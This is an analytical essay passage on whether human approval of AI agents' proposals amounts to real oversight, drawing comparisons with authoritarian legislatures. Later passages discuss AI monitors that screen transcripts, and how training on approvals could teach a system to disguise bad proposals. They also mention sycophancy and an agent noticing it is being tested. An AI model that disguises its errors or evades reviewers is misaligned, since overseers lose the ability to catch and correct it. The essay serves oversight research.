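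Duma and colleagues do not count these instructions as evaluation. That seems too strict in some cases, because a person who reads the code, finds a fault and tells an agent to fix it has reviewed it. Their remaining category is too generous, since it includes comments like "thanks". People who do review AI-written code may also examine it more closely than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code, although worse code would also need more rounds.

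Revisions are weaker evidence of real review when the record doesn't show whether people or AI agents made them. If AI agents also make substantial revisions at 40 percent of the companies where people do not, then among the 150 companies with 99 percent approval, substantial revisions occur at 42 of the 60 with real review and about 41 of the 90 with nominal review. The chance that a company's review is real is then about 50 percent if the record shows only that its proposals were substantially revised, compared with 77 percent if it shows that people made the revisions.

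A useful record therefore has to show who raised the objection as well as who wrote the new text. A person who objects to a passage causes the change even if an agent does the rewriting, whereas the agent causes it when a person only clicks to accept its correction, although the person could have refused. Account names don't reliably distinguish people from agents, because some automated reviewers use ordinary user accounts. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from their human-written sample after finding that AI agents had created them.

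Labels identifying AI-written code can also get lost. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains that a label can become detached when programmers combine several changes into one or copy code elsewhere, and recommends testing whether labels survive these routine operations. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that they valued clear statements of where AI-written code came from and who was responsible for it, though the survey relied on their own accounts of what they did.

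### What to examine besides approvals

First drafts are the most useful record for AI proposals, as they are for Chinese bills. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting its dates or the customer it applies to. The approval rate is 100 percent, yet the agent would keep making serious mistakes if left alone. She suggests also reporting the share approved without any human change. If staff approve 99 of 100 proposals but correct 60 of them first, that share is 39 percent. The content of the corrections matters too, because fixing a comma and stopping a command aimed at the wrong system each count as one change.

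An agent's first draft may already reflect human decisions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company. Some listed things an agent must never delete. Others agreed a plan with the agent beforehand or wrote the most important piece of code themselves. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Comparing the agent's draft with the final code would miss this earlier influence, so the instructions and plans belong in the record too. But the developers tended to assume an agent had followed its plan, so a good plan does not show that anyone checked the result.

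Approval rates can easily omit withdrawn proposals. Suppose an agent makes 120 proposals and the user abandons 20 of them, for example by closing the session or asking for something else. If the user approves 99 of the remaining 100, the reported approval rate is 99 percent, but only 82.5 percent of all proposals went ahead. The abandoned proposals were not necessarily bad. Most of the Russian government's failed bills had become unnecessary, and a user may also drop a task for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. The record needs at least a brief reason for each withdrawal.

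Delay is useful evidence if it measures time spent reviewing rather than waiting in a queue. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they failed, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

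Other signs of diligence were less reliable. Participants who missed a defect were usually confident that their code was right, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the failures. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement did not distinguish successes from failures. Participants spent more of their time not typing in the successful cases, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log that shows many clicks could therefore come from someone who is barely reviewing the work.

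Reviewers may also catch more defects just after they have seen the agent fail. When a task with a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But an organization that tests its reviewers just after a well-publicized failure may overestimate how well they usually catch defects.

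Who picks the reviewers affects their independence and skill. The Chinese Communist Party chooses delegates partly for loyalty, and a company can choose reviewers who rarely cause delays. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who rated themselves advanced in the programming language fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Approval from someone who uses AI agents every day but doesn't know the subject should therefore provide little reassurance.

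A person or system also selects what the reviewers see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent they are. Niu suggests keeping a record of the documents an AI system found but left out, with a reason for each. A lawyer could then notice if the system kept leaving out rulings against the client. Such a record seems especially valuable because reviewers can't object to an omission they don't know about.

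The treatment of the last person who objected may be better evidence of whether people can safely object than a written right to do so. Brazil's deputies had such a right in 1968, and within months dozens of them had lost their seats. Employees who object are more likely to face a bad appraisal or a reputation for slowing colleagues down. Niu argues that someone who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong takes the full blame, while someone who follows it can blame the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists one remedy, which is to require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that approval no longer takes less paperwork.

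If nobody has ever objected, there is no last objector to examine. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals, since people may not know about the process or may fear the consequences of using it. The same applies to reviewers. A manager could privately ask them which recent proposals they had doubts about, much as researchers would need to ask Chinese delegates what they really think.

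Finally, a refusal has to prevent the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks after doing something irreversible is notifying the user, not giving them control. Software can also fail to enforce a refusal. Jarmak found that missing components in her own approval queue let programs run without waiting for a person. She recommends refusing actions in a contained test environment, and disabling parts of the approval system one at a time, to see whether any actions still run.

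A refusal that works technically may still fail if the organization reverses it. *LAAF* (2026) says that effective oversight depends on an institution's willingness to accept the downsides of an override. The Brazilian government set aside the Chamber's refusal by decree the next day. A company manager might similarly approve whatever the reviewer has just refused, so the record should include the final outcome of each refused proposal.

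Some tests do not need these records. Planting errors among the proposals shows directly how often reviewers catch them, and an AI system's known error rate indicates roughly how many refusals to expect. Setting a target number of refusals would be much less useful, because reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless proposals.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Authoritarian rulers choose the legislators who vote on their bills, whereas people formally command AI systems, and an AI agent cannot normally dismiss its user. In this respect, the user is more like the Ming emperor, who had authority over the people who wrote his drafts, than like a legislature. The nearest equivalent of the ruler is usually the company or government that uses the AI system, because it picks the reviewers and can punish them. The AI agents are more like its ministries.

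A reviewer who stops an agent from deleting a customer's files constrains the agent on the company's behalf, but one who refuses a decision that the company wants constrains the company itself. Cigna chose which tests it would pay for, so a doctor who refused to sign the resulting denials would have been opposing an employer's policy more than correcting a computer. Evidence that reviewers catch an AI's mistakes does not show that they could refuse a decision the company wants.

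People with formal authority over AI agents can also be managed by AI, when other AI systems determine most of what comes to their attention. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

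Such a small share could be enough if the monitors are good. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 shows something seriously wrong. People who read 50 random transcripts a week would find a bad one about once every 200 weeks. If the monitors flagged every bad transcript, and people chose their 50 at random from the 100,000 flagged, they would read two to five bad ones a week. If the monitors missed the bad ones, people would never see them. Human oversight on this scale is therefore only about as good as the monitors, and people's approval rate would not reveal that the monitors had failed.

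Training makes AI systems differ more deeply from rulers. A ruler who drops an unpopular tax knows that the assembly would object. If developers train an AI system on people's approvals, the training adjusts what it proposes to their objections, even if the system doesn't predict any objection when it writes a proposal. This adjustment could be a real human constraint or something much worse.

Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, 20 of them bad, and reviewers notice and reject 12 of the bad ones. The approval rate, or share of proposals accepted, is 88 percent. Training the system on these decisions could raise the rate to 100 percent in three ways. The system might learn what the reviewers want and make no bad proposals. It might avoid only the 12 kinds they noticed and keep making the other 8. Or it might learn to disguise those 12, so that the reviewers approve all 20.

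Politicians also mislead the people who vote on their plans. Officials may have hidden the true cost of the Three Gorges Dam until delegates had approved it. An official has to decide to mislead, but an AI system could learn to do it because training rewarded whatever reviewers accepted. Niu cites research in which language models agreed with users' mistaken views, so there is some evidence for this worry. Outsiders may also exploit reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

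For this reason, the idea that an unbroken run of approvals may hide objections the proposer anticipated needs more care when applied to AI than to legislatures. If approvals rise after training, the system may have improved, or it may have become better at getting past the reviewers. Telling which requires checking the quality of the proposals by a method the training did not reward.

AI agents also produce far more proposals than any government. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a similar problem oversight saturation and notes that it can begin long before any visible failure. But the experience of legislatures suggests that reducing the volume would not be enough. The Supreme Soviet passed only ten to twenty laws a year and still approved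 everything, because its members had little time or information and no safe way to refuse.

Despite all these differences, a high approval rate still proves little, and revisions may still come from someone other than the reviewers. The finding that objections need outside backing applies mainly to people who might have to refuse something their employer wants. It matters less for someone using a coding agent on a personal project, who can usually say no. The research gives little guidance on systems that learn from approval, because a legislature's votes do not retrain the people who write its bills as directly.

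AI should be easier to study than legislatures in one respect. Nobody can rerun the Chinese legislative process without the Standing Committee to see what the ministries would have done. But a company can often give an agent the same task many times in a test environment, sometimes with human review and sometimes without. Comparing the results would measure fairly directly how much review constrains the agent. The comparison would miss any influence that reviewers had already had through training, and a capable agent might notice that it was being tested. A company could reduce the first problem by also testing an earlier version of the system, from before it was trained on reviewers' decisions.
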